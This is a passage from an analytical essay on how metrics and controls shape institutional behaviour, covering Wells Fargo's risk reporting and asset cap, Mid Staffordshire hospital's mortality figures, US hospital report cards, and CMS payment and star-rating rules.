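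| 2012 | A project team advised the division to stop raising sales goals | Tolstedt's leadership team | The division cut the 2013 goals slightly, to a level still out of reach |
| September 2012 | The West Coast head, Lisa Stevens, told Loughlin that the goals were unrealistic | Loughlin, who questioned the division before a management risk committee | Raphaelson told the committee that unsuitable sales were within "acceptable tolerance rates", and Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin |
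| February 2013 | A count of 1,142 dismissals and resignations in 2012 | The company's head of human resources | She did not recall reading it in detail |
| April 2014 | About 1,000 dismissals in 2013 | The management risk committee | Loughlin and the head of human resources objected, but left the remedy to Tolstedt |

The 2010 entry comes from the Los Angeles Times (2017) and the OCC's review, and the other entries come from the directors' report. The bank's 2012 response to the project team comes closest to meeting the test of decision relevance, because lowering the sales goal might have reduced revenue. But the cut was small and did not change the basic arrangement.

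Before 2014, the board's audit committee received some figures on sales misconduct. The figures were in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, grouped with embezzlement and expense fraud, and the summaries at the front almost never mentioned them. Loughlin added sales practices to the board's list of major risks only in early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had exposed the problem.

In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked for a briefing. Stumpf told the drafting team to include the number of dismissals. A draft said that about 1% of the regional bank's employees had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and in 2014, but someone removed the figure during a conference call. None of the participants interviewed by the directors' lawyers remembered why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, called the figure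 unreliable, although the head of investigations had defended it. He had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. The committee was told that 230 people had lost their jobs, which was about one eleventh of that total and came from a single investigation. Its members left thinking the problem was mostly confined to Southern California.

Directors still believed the 230 figure in February 2016, when another board committee set Tolstedt's pay for 2015. Stumpf argued for treating all his senior executives alike, and the committee agreed, though it might have decided differently with the right number. The audit committee received accurate totals for 2014 and 2015 that May, but management didn't announce the end of the sales goals until September, five days after the bank settled with its regulators and the dismissals became a public scandal. Within weeks Tolstedt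 had lost $19 million in stock awards.

The reporting lines were only part of the problem, since even an independent risk officer won't do much about a figure he thinks is harmless. Loughlin did not work for Tolstedt, yet in December 2014 he told the risk committee's chair that her division had a "good story" to tell. Two months later his staff lowered the risk rating from high to medium, and he and the head of human resources advised against cutting anyone's pay over it. The company's chief operational risk officer, who was also outside the division, had considered 1,000 dismissals a year fairly low for a business of that size.

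Regulators tried to hold the control staff personally responsible. According to the OCC (2025), Russ Anderson failed to credibly challenge the division's incentive program from 2013 to 2016. The OCC thus expected her to oppose a plan that her own boss was defending. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that a settlement eliminated her $10 million penalty, and that two former executives paid $150,000 instead of $8.5 million. The OCC told Banking Dive that all its actions in the matter had been warranted.

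### Whether independent risk officers help

Wells Fargo's directors concluded that a strong central risk function works best, and in 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees out of its divisions' control. Research on the 2007–2008 financial crisis gives this idea some support. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared 2006 governance data on 372 American banks with the banks' stock returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board performed significantly better than the rest, while those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive performed significantly worse.

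"Significantly" here means that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and doesn't indicate how big it was. The comparison may also rest on few banks, since only 49 of the 372 had a chief risk officer on the executive board. Most of the other risk arrangements in the study had no detectable relationship with performance.

The same comparison could come out the other way in a boom. Aebi and colleagues point out that banks were earning returns on equity of around 30% before the crisis, and that a firm risk officer would have made a bank look worse than its competitors in those years. Having the risk officer report to the board also helps only if the board wants to hear about risk, and other studies the paper cites found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis.

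A second line of research measures the overall standing of risk managers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index for American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. According to Aebi and colleagues, the index combines five variables, including whether the chief risk officer sits on the executive board, and covers 74 large companies. Those with a high index in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, had a smaller share of bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. In the 2013 journal version, which covers 1995 to 2010, a higher index went with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets afterwards.

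Banks choose their risk officers, which makes the officers' effect hard to measure. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have been safer anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself from 2000 to 2008, which removes the effect of any permanent caution at the company. They also adjusted for the effect of past risk on present controls. But if a new chief executive sells the risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year, it is very hard to separate the officer's influence from the chief executive's.

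Banks that were required to add risk oversight offer a cleaner comparison than banks that chose to. After the crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act required bank holding companies with over $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with over $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) treats this requirement as a natural experiment, but it bears more on whether having a committee or an officer matters than on whom the officer reports to.

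All these studies measure a bank's own losses and returns. Bad mortgages eventually cost a bank a lot of money, so a competent risk officer has reason to object to them. Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts cost it little until they became public, and even the lawyers managing the 2015 lawsuit expected modest damages. The evidence from the crisis may therefore overstate how much an independent risk officer does about harm to customers.

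### The cap on the bank's assets

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company, made the bank's growth depend on its risk controls. Its *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) barred Wells Fargo's total assets, averaged over two quarters, from exceeding their level at the end of 2017, which Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018) puts at $1.95 trillion. To remove the cap, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get them approved, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts acceptable to the regulator. The plans had to give the staff who oversee compliance and operational risk their own reporting lines to the chief risk officer and the board.

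The 2018 asset cap gave Wells Fargo a commercial reason to fix its controls. Fixing them had previously threatened sales, but under the cap the bank could not grow until it did so. Wells Fargo expected the sanctions to reduce its 2018 profit by up to $400 million, according to MediaPost's *Wells Fargo To Take A Hit On Growth*. The cost of delay rose each year. If the bank's assets would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have had about $450 billion more in assets after seven years.

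The Federal Reserve measured the bank's compliance and decided whether it had passed, so no one at Wells Fargo could waive the requirement. The Fed later let the bank leave certain loans out of the calculation, but it had to amend the order to do so. The amendment left a record of the change that discretionary bonus scoring would not have left.

The cap didn't produce quick results. The order set a September 2018 deadline for the outside review, but the cap lasted until June 2025. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* recounts that regulators fined the bank $250 million in 2021 over problems that included its mortgage division, and that the bank agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the consumer regulator in December 2022. The cap also didn't end the sales goals, which the bank had dropped sixteen months before the order.

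There is better reason to think that the cap kept the bank working on its controls. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it after reviewing the outside assessments and completing one of its own. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes a statement by Michael Barr, a Fed governor, that credited management, the board and "strict supervision". Barr had been in charge of supervision until February 2025, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its value. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review.

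## Death rates and a savings plan at Mid Staffordshire hospital

Wells Fargo had to improve its controls before the Federal Reserve would let it grow. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, which ran hospitals in Stafford and Cannock in central England, also needed a regulator's permission, in its case to become a *foundation trust*. This is a type of National Health Service (NHS) body that can keep its surpluses, borrow money and operate without direct central government control. The regulator, Monitor, wanted to see sound finances. It approved the trust in February 2008, and about two months later the hospital inspectorate began investigating why so many of the trust's emergency patients had died.

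The inspectorate's report, *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Healthcare Commission, 2009), draws on more than 300 interviews and 1,000 documents. In March 2006 the trust's directors expected a £10 million shortfall in the coming year and decided to save that amount, about 8% of turnover, largely by removing at least 150 posts. Regional officials later said they had required savings of only 3.5%, or about £4.4 million, so more than half of the target may have been the trust's own choice. The trust said it needed the full amount to balance its books. In April 2006 the directors also noted that the financial side of their application would be "easier to handle if the trust were on a firmer financial footing".

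The directors planned for two thirds of the lost posts to be non-clinical. In the year to April 2007, the number of nurses fell by the equivalent of nearly 130 full-time posts. Inspectors had already criticized the trust in 2002 for low nursing numbers. The Commission found no sign that the board had assessed the risk to patients. For much of 2006 the board lacked a permanent medical director, a permanent director of nursing, or both.

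### How the standardized mortality ratio works

A hospital with frail patients will have more deaths than one with healthy patients, even if both give equally good care. The *hospital standardized mortality ratio*, which the Dr Foster Research Unit at Imperial College London developed, tries to allow for this:

ratio = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

Expected deaths are the number that would have occurred if the hospital's patients had died at the national rate for similar patients. The comparison accounts for diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation and whether the patient was admitted as an emergency. A ratio of 100 is average, and 125 means 25% more deaths than expected.

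The table shows an invented hospital with 1,000 patients. Nationally, 2% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk patients die. In the last column, the hospital has the same patients but has recorded 50 of the high-risk ones as low-risk.

| | Correct records | 50 patients in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800, so 16 expected deaths | 850, so 17 expected deaths |
| High-risk patients | 200, so 40 expected deaths | 150, so 30 expected deaths |
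| Total expected deaths | 56 | 47 |
| Ratio if 56 patients die | 100 | 119 |
| Ratio if 70 patients die | 125 | 149 |

In April 2007 Dr Foster published a ratio of 127 for Mid Staffordshire. Its figure for the three years to March 2006 was 125, the fourth highest in England. Both figures cover a period before the main nursing cuts, so the cuts can't have caused them. They suggest that the trust already had a problem when it cut staff. The directors could have known this earlier, because the trust bought Dr Foster's monitoring software in early 2006. But it only began to monitor clinical outcomes after the ratio became public.

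### The argument that the records were wrong

The trust's managers attributed the high ratio to coding, the work of turning doctors' notes into standard diagnosis codes. This was a serious argument because incomplete coding can raise the ratio. If coders leave out a patient's heart failure, the patient appears healthier in the data, and the formula produces a lower number of expected deaths. In the table, this kind of error gives an average hospital a ratio of 119.

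Bad care may move the ratio much less. If 5% of the deaths at an average hospital are avoidable, a hospital with twice as many avoidable deaths would have a ratio of only 105. The gap between observed and expected deaths is therefore a poor estimate of how many deaths bad care caused.

The trust's coding was also bad. Consultants reported in early 2007 that the trust recorded too few of its patients' other illnesses, and auditors later found that only 59.9% of secondary diagnoses were correct. Regional officials took the explanation seriously enough to commission a University of Birmingham study of whether coding accounted for the high ratios at six local trusts.

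Later figures give the managers some further support. From July to September 2008, the trust's ratio for emergency patients was 79.7, and 7.8% of the patients counted in it died. In the same months of 2005, part of the year when the ratio was 127, 7.6% died. Since the share of patients who died was about the same, much of the fall in the ratio probably came from a rise in expected deaths, either because patients were sicker or because coders recorded their illnesses more fully. The comparison is rough, since the 127 covers a whole year and ratios can be lower in summer.

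But coding can't fully explain the hospital's high mortality figures. The Healthcare Commission found that the raw death rate for adult emergency patients, which doesn't depend on coding, was significantly high in all three years it examined. The local population was healthier than average, which makes it less likely that the hospital simply had sicker patients. The mortality ratio for planned admissions gave no cause for concern, although the trust's coding problems presumably affected those records too.

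Even with a good argument about coding, the trust needed to investigate further. Its doctors volunteered to review 70 deaths, used no standard form, and reported that most were predictable, with no problems in care. When the Commission's clinical advisers read the notes of 30 patients who had died, they found at least one unsatisfactory element of care in many of them. That doesn't prove that any of the 30 would have lived with better care, but it does show that the trust's reviewers missed problems.

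The published ratio changed one spending decision, and the trust hired a new coding manager and more coders. Hiring nurses would only have added to costs, but coders could also pay for themselves because the NHS pays hospitals according to the diagnoses and treatments they record. The directors' objectives for 2008/09 included better coding to "recover all income".

### Who else had warnings

Patients had been complaining for years. A review of 2004/05 found 11 complaints about nursing per 10,000 occupied bed days at the trust, against 3.88 at a typical trust. Formal complaints rose from 14 in January 2007 to 40 in February, most of them about basic nursing. The minutes of the committee that received these figures mention only how quickly the trust was replying. One annual report grouped 227 complaints under "all aspects of clinical care", so a director could not have distinguished complaints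 about rude staff from complaints about patients not being fed.

The staff were worried too. In a 2006 survey, 27% said they would be happy to be treated at the trust, compared with 42% of staff nationally. The board called the result disappointing. Between July and September 2007, staff filed 93 incident reports about staffing levels, and nobody drew the board's attention to them. The board discussed the staff survey, the mortality ratio and a review of the emergency department only in private, so outsiders would have had trouble learning any of this.

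Several outside bodies had some of the information. After Dr Foster published its ratios, the regional health authority called in the heads of five trusts, accepted Mid Staffordshire's account of what it was doing, and concentrated on hospitals that worried it more. The local body that bought care from the trust left the regional authority to deal with the ratio. It was also reassured by the Healthcare Commission's annual ratings and the scrutiny that came with the foundation trust application. But the Commission's ratings were weak evidence. In October 2008, while investigating the trust, it published a rating of "good" for the trust's quality of services, based largely on the trust's own assessment.

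Approval went ahead partly because these bodies relied on one another. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, concluded that agencies had failed to share their concerns and had assumed monitoring or intervention was someone else's job. Francis gave the mortality figures some credit for uncovering the truth, but gave more to a determined group of patients and relatives who kept complaining.

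### Finance as a gate, quality as information

Weak finances could have stopped the application. In May 2007 the directors heard that their financial risk score had fallen, that Monitor looked for a score of at least three, and that only "a major increase in surplus" could raise theirs to four. No comparable minimum applied to the mortality ratio, the complaints or the staff survey, so the directors could do nothing about those figures and the application would still proceed.

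The sums were small. The trust had a surplus of £1.12 million in 2006/07. A review in late 2007 found it was 120 nurses short and proposed spending £1.7 million to strengthen the nursing workforce. Spending that much in 2006/07 would have turned the surplus into a deficit of about £0.6 million. Recruitment began in January 2008, but the board agreed to the full investment only in March, after it had foundation status and knew an investigation was coming. The threat of an investigation therefore probably did more to get nurses hired than the death rate had by itself.

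Monitor's interests also influenced what the trust wrote down. In August 2007 the private board minutes devoted two pages to the hospital laundry and one to all clinical matters. The board secretary explained that she recorded discussions of finance and the laundry more fully because Monitor would look for evidence of debate about them. She said the minutes did not reflect the balance of the directors' discussions. If she was right, the minutes exaggerate the board's neglect of care, though the directors could not point to any other evidence that they had examined care closely.

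One measure of patient care did affect how the hospital worked: the government's target that no patient should spend more than four hours in an emergency department. Managers sometimes asked doctors to leave seriously ill patients and treat people with minor ailments before their four hours ran out. Staff also moved patients to a nearby unit to "stop the clock", although the unit had no assigned staff and some of the patients were quite unwell. The target measured waiting time but not what happened to patients afterwards, so pressure to meet it drew effort away from the sickest, much as the multitask model predicts.

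Monitor could have postponed its decision until outside doctors had read a sample of the dead patients' notes. Rejecting the trust automatically over a ratio of 127 would have been harsh, given how much coding can affect the figure. A postponement would have delayed financial freedom by a few months for a well-run hospital with bad records, and given a dangerous one a commercial reason to cooperate with the review. As it was, Monitor intervened in March 2009, appointing an interim chair and directing the trust to appoint an interim chief executive.

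### League tables since 2025

NHS England, the body that runs the health service, has ranked hospital trusts in public league tables since 2025. It scores each trust from 1 (best) to 4 on a range of measures, then uses the average score to place the trust in one of four segments. Under the *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26*, a trust in financial deficit can do no better than segment 3, whatever its other results. NHS England calls this rule an "override" because it replaces the average.

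The third-quarter update to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* reports that 119 trusts were in deficit and that eight changed segment because of the cap. By the fourth quarter, NHS England counted 108 trusts in deficit. Six trusts, including Barts Health in London, moved to a better segment once the cap no longer applied to them. The cap makes no difference to a trust whose other scores already put it in segment 3 or 4.

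NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* keeps the deficit rule as the only override. It replaces the old division into quarters with statistical thresholds to make improvement easier to track. It also increases the number of measures for acute hospitals from 23 to 35, according to Patient Safety Learning. One scored measure is the Summary Hospital Mortality Indicator, which, like the Dr Foster ratio, compares actual deaths with expected deaths.

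Mortality therefore has little weight in these tables. If all 35 measures counted equally, having the worst mortality score instead of the best would worsen a trust's average by 3/35, or about 0.09 on the four-point scale. With 23 measures, the difference would have been 0.13. Some of the 35 don't count toward the average, so the current effect is slightly larger than 0.09. A trust with a very high death rate could still reach segment 1 if its other results were good, whereas a trust with a deficit could not, even if its care was excellent.

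NHS England has other ways to act on poor care. Its regional teams rate each trust's leadership separately, can take account of whistleblowers and coroners' reports, and may step in whatever the trust's segment. But these steps depend on the teams' judgement, while the deficit rule applies automatically. The segment also affects a trust's future, because trusts in segments 1 and 2 with well-rated leadership are the most likely to qualify for more financial freedom and "advanced foundation trust" status.

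NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, calls the rule "too blunt an instrument" and notes that it also applies to trusts that receive deficit support. The rule has some merit, because overspending at one hospital uses money that could treat patients at another, and a deficit is harder to dispute than a mortality ratio. Those reasons could justify a financial minimum, but they don't justify giving a trust with a persistently high death rate a good rating before outsiders have investigated.

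NHS plans for 2025/26 included efficiency savings of £11 billion, or 7.1%, according to O'Mahony (2026) in *Month 12 financial position 2025/26*. That is close to the 8% savings target that Mid Staffordshire set itself in 2006. NHS officials had classed 44% of the planned 2025/26 savings as high-risk.

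## Publishing hospital quality and paying for it in the United States

The Mid Staffordshire trust responded to the publication of its death rate by hiring clinical coders. In Wisconsin, most hospitals with bad published maternity figures worked to improve the care itself. Researchers there could also separate the effect of publishing a figure from that of showing it only to the hospital.

In fall 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers around Madison that buys health care for their staff, published *QualityCounts*, a safety report on 24 local hospitals. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, with separate ratings for maternity, cardiac care, and hip and knee surgery. The report appeared in the Madison newspaper and went to many workers' homes. It listed the best hospitals at the top and the worst at the bottom.

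*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals, which the researchers randomly assigned to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report. About nine months later, they asked the hospitals' chief executives, medical directors and quality directors what improvement work was under way. A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), used state records to measure patient outcomes over two years.

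| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the baseline comparison | 24 | 41 | 46 |
| Maternity improvement activities under way, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Cardiac improvement activities under way, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce hemorrhage after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores in 2001 (follow-up) | 8 | 15 | 12 |
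| Share of these that still had poor scores two years later | 1 of 8 | two thirds | almost two thirds |

The hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own maternity results as the hospitals whose results appeared in the newspaper, but far fewer acted on them. The improvement work also seems to have helped. Among hospitals in the public report, the nine whose maternity ratings improved averaged 5.7 improvement activities under way, and the ten whose ratings stayed the same averaged 2.6.

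Publication apparently moved effort toward the weaknesses the newspaper had printed but didn't make quality more important in general. In all three groups, hospitals put most of their quality work into pain control, restraints and preventing falls. The groups were also similar in how much their boards discussed quality and how much they used incentives and rewards. Hibbard and colleagues counted activities but not their cost, so we can't tell whether any hospital gave up much money for them.

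### How strong the Wisconsin evidence is

The Alliance chose the 24 public-report hospitals because they were in its area, so they were not a random sample. They resembled the others in size and earlier performance, but years of dealing with a demanding group of employers may have made them more responsive. The numbers are also small. Poor scores are partly bad luck, so some hospitals will improve without doing anything. But this should have helped the private-report hospitals just as much, and only about a third of their poor scorers improved.

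For hospitals as a whole, the advantage of publishing is less certain. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, hospitals with public reports and those with private reports improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. The similarity between public and private reporting depended on one large regional hospital in the public report, whose rating had fallen. Without it, the average improvement was 0.69 for public reports, 0.37 for private ones and 0.10 for none, but excluding a hospital after seeing its result is questionable. The evidence that publication works better than private feedback is therefore much stronger for the worst hospitals than for the average one.

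According to a review in The Hospitalist, nearly a dozen published studies have examined whether public reporting stimulates improvement work, and they show fairly consistently that it does.

### Reputation without lost patients

Hibbard and colleagues found no sign in Wisconsin that publishing works by driving patients away from low-rated hospitals. They examined 2,234 hospital stays among people covered by the Alliance's employers, from the year before publication and the year after, and found no shift away from those hospitals. Just after publication, only 4% of the people who had come across the report had used it to choose or recommend a hospital.

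However, people remembered which hospitals had done badly. Before publication, 40% of people surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Among those who had come across the report, the figure was 63% soon afterward and 46% two years later. Managers of hospitals with poor scores had expected the report to hurt their public image, but they had not expected to lose market share.

A damaged reputation can still cost money. The area's hospitals raised an average of $250,000 a year from fundraising, and they had to recruit doctors and nurses. But the local market probably made it unusually hard for patients to leave. More than 85% of the area's doctors belonged to groups that practiced at only one hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors. None of the area's hospitals was for-profit, compared with 27% nationally. Owners who care mainly about profit might do less about an embarrassing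 figure that doesn't drive patients away, but we can't tell from the Wisconsin results whether they would.

Publication also made managers more critical of the data. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents at the public-report hospitals rated the report's validity 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 at the private-report hospitals. The lower a public-report hospital's maternity score, the less its managers trusted the figures. Managers who received equally low scores in private showed no such pattern, which suggests that embarrassment caused some of the distrust. Managers at the public-report hospitals still worked to improve care despite their distrust. When Hibbard and colleagues asked these hospitals how their scores would improve, 62% mentioned better care and 15% mentioned only changes in coding.

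### Death rates for heart surgeons

Hospitals can also improve a score by choosing their patients. In December 1990 the New York health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates that November.

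New York's death rate after bypass surgery fell by more than 40% in five years, after adjustment for how sick the patients were, according to Cost Management for Cardiac Care's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (1997). Part of the improvement was nationwide. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarizes a study in which deaths after bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% in the country as a whole. (Medicare is the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65.) On those figures, New York's death rate was about 17% lower than if it had followed the national trend.

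New Jersey offers some evidence that reporting programs contributed to lower mortality. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compared regions that published surgical results or ran formal improvement programs with the rest of the country. New Jersey was the only one of these regions to start its program between 1994 and 1999, and the only one where adjusted mortality fell significantly relative to other areas in those years. The comparison groups publishing with improvement programs, so it can't separate their effects.

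All these figures cover only patients who had the operation. An invented example shows why that matters. A surgeon has 200 possible patients, each with a 3% risk of dying in surgery according to their records. The surgeon can see that 20 of them are frail, which the records don't show. Those 20 have a 12% risk, and the other 180 have a 2% risk. Without surgery, a quarter of the frail patients would die.

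| | Operates on all 200 | Turns away the 20 frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 6 | 3.6 |
| Expected deaths, based on the records | 6 | 5.4 |
| Score (100 is average, lower is better) | 100 | 67 |
| Deaths among frail patients who have no surgery | 0 | 5 |
| Total deaths among the 200 | 6 | 8.6 |

The surgeon's score improves by a third even though the surgeon is no more skilled, and more patients die. This is a form of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone falsifying a record.

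Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, describe two further reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients, even if the records are complete. One is that differences in skill probably matter most for the sickest patients, so a poor surgeon who operates only on healthy people can look almost as good as an excellent one. The other is that luck affects the scores. With six expected deaths, the surgeon in the example has about a one in seven chance of nine or more, which would produce a published score of at least 150. A surgeon who is more worried about ranking near the bottom than eager to rank near the top will avoid the patients whose results are hardest to predict.

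Dranove and colleagues cite a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass. In the same survey, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients for the operation, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

### Following the patients who might have had surgery

To check this against behavior, Dranove and colleagues followed elderly Medicare patients admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they later had surgery. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, whereas surgeons can decline to do a planned bypass. The data covered about 1.8 million patients from 1987 to 1994. The researchers measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on each patient in the year before the heart attack. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania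 with those in other states.

Among heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year, average spending in the year before fell 9% in the two states with report cards, from $1,867 in 1990 to $1,702 in 1994. It rose 3% in the rest of the country and fell 3% in three neighboring states. For heart attack patients in general, prior spending rose about 9% both in the two states and elsewhere. Bypasses in the two states were therefore going to healthier patients over time, even though heart attack patients there were not becoming healthier overall.

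The report cards also raised an elderly heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, with the whole increase among healthier patients. Sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital during the previous year, became less likely to have angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than those of healthier patients. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but did not change significantly in the other. Hospital spending rose by 3% to 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

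The report cards also did some good. As supporters of publication had hoped, more of the sickest heart attack patients were treated at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues took as a rough indicator of quality.

Research summarized by California Healthline was more favorable to New York's program. The share of New York bypass patients who went out of state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, which seems to be evidence against surgeons turning people away. Elderly heart attack patients also became more likely to have a bypass after the program began. But frail patients whom New York surgeons refuse may not have surgery anywhere, so they wouldn't be counted among those who travelled. Dranove and colleagues also found an increase in operations, but they looked at who received them.

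Dranove's evidence has limits too, because only two states had these report cards and something else may have changed there in the same years. The data also end about two years after Pennsylvania began publishing, before slower improvements in surgery could have had their full effect. Bypass surgery quite possibly became safer in New York while very sick patients found it harder to get. Still, a study that includes patients who never had surgery is better for judging the overall effect on patients than one that leaves them out.

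Maternity wards have less opportunity for this kind of gaming because they can't easily turn away women in labor. This may partly explain why publication worked better in Wisconsin. An alternative is to publish results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who had a procedure, as Pennsylvania later did for heart attacks.

### Paying for data and penalizing readmissions

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, ties some of its payments to quality reporting. According to CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025), hospitals that report the required data on outpatient care get a 2.6% increase in their rates for 2026, while hospitals that fail to report it get 0.6%. The two-point difference is worth about $2 million a year to a hospital that receives $100 million from these payments. The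 increase depends on reporting the data, so a hospital that submits very poor figures on time still gets the full amount.

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, created by the Affordable Care Act, instead cuts Medicare payments to hospitals where more patients than average return after treatment for conditions such as a heart attack. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that 2,334 hospitals (80%) face cuts in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from 2,304 (78%) the year before.

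This doesn't mean hospitals are getting worse. The new penalties are the first to count patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, so the two years aren't fully comparable. The standard is also relative, so it would still penalize many hospitals if readmissions fell everywhere. Eighty percent of hospitals can do worse than average on at least one condition because the penalty program covers several. A hospital with an even chance of being worse than average on each of three unrelated conditions would be worse on at least one seven times out of eight.

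Four in five hospitals pay the penalty, so it is unlikely to embarrass anyone much, and its effect probably depends on its size. It works like the safety reward in the multitask model. Managers can compare the penalty with the cost of preventing readmissions and pay it if that is cheaper. A readmission penalty also needs a count of deaths beside it, because patients who die at home are not readmitted. A hospital can lower its readmissions by preparing patients better for going home or by refusing a bed to someone who needs one.

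### A safety cap in the federal star ratings

CMS also publishes an overall rating of one to five stars for each hospital. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a briefing for hospitals, CMS puts 52 measures on a common scale and sorts them into five groups. Deaths, safety, readmissions and patient experience each count for 22% of the total score, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. The safety group has eight measures, six of which track infections that patients catch in hospital. CMS then sorts hospitals with similar amounts of data into five clusters by total score, and the highest-scoring cluster gets five stars.

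Until 2026, safety affected a hospital's star rating only through its 22% weight in the total score. A safety score 1.5 points below average on the common scale lowered the total by 0.22 × 1.5, or 0.33. The hospital could make up for that by scoring about 0.42 above average in the other four groups, since 0.78 × 0.42 is also about 0.33. A hospital that was strong in those groups could therefore get five stars with one of the lowest safety scores in the country.

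CMS changed its rules in November 2025 so that a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get no more than four stars in the 2026 ratings. NHS England applies a similar cap to hospitals in financial deficit. Good scores on other measures cannot lift a hospital above the CMS cap, but the cap lowered only 15 of the 3,203 ratings. TechTarget's *385 hospitals get top marks in CMS' 2026 Hospital Star Ratings drop* reports that the number of five-star hospitals rose by nearly 100 from the year before.

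From 2027, CMS will replace the cap with a broader rule that takes one star from every hospital in the lowest quarter for safety, except those that already have only one. According to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*, the agency estimated from 2024 data that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the deduction would have lowered the ratings of 459, or 16%.

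The new rule still keeps unsafe hospitals from getting five stars. Below that level, it deducts one star, which good results elsewhere can offset. A hospital with four-star results and poor safety will get three stars, the same as a safer hospital with middling results. CMS has replaced a strict rule that affected almost no hospitals with a looser one that affects hundreds. This is probably an improvement, since the old cap did nothing about unsafe hospitals with two, three or four stars.

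Because the threshold is the lowest quarter, a hospital can't know in advance what score it needs. It might improve and still lose a star because others improved more. CMS acknowledged this, but argued that hospitals still have room to improve on every safety measure. A relative threshold has the advantage of rising as hospitals get safer, so no one has to argue for a stricter one. The rule applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, and many smaller hospitals treat too few patients to have that many.

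The Wisconsin results suggest another weakness. Hibbard and colleagues thought that a report must make the worst performers immediately obvious to motivate them, but CMS does not publicly identify the hospitals it has capped. Visitors to its website see four stars, which looks like a good rating. A hospital can tell from its own report that it lost a star, and a determined outsider could calculate this from the data and software that CMS publishes, but few patients will do so.

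The November 2025 rule also loosened several safety restrictions on surgery. Medicare has long kept a list of procedures it pays for only when the patient is admitted to hospital. CMS is phasing out the list over three years, starting with 285 mostly musculoskeletal procedures. It also dropped five of its criteria for excluding procedures from ambulatory surgical centers, which do same-day operations outside hospitals, and turned them into "nonbinding physician considerations for patient safety". The centers gained 560 procedures for 2026. CMS argues that recovery times have shortened and that patients may pay less, and a doctor who knows the patient may well judge the risk better than regulators setting a national list. But the five criteria no longer exclude any procedure, and the centers that will now weigh them earn money from each additional operation.

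## Executive pay tied to environmental, social and safety targets

Large American companies that tie executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as goals for safety, diversity or pollution, usually tie only part of the annual bonus to them. All the ESG targets together usually count for a smaller share of that bonus than the 22% that safety counts for in a hospital's total score in the federal star ratings.

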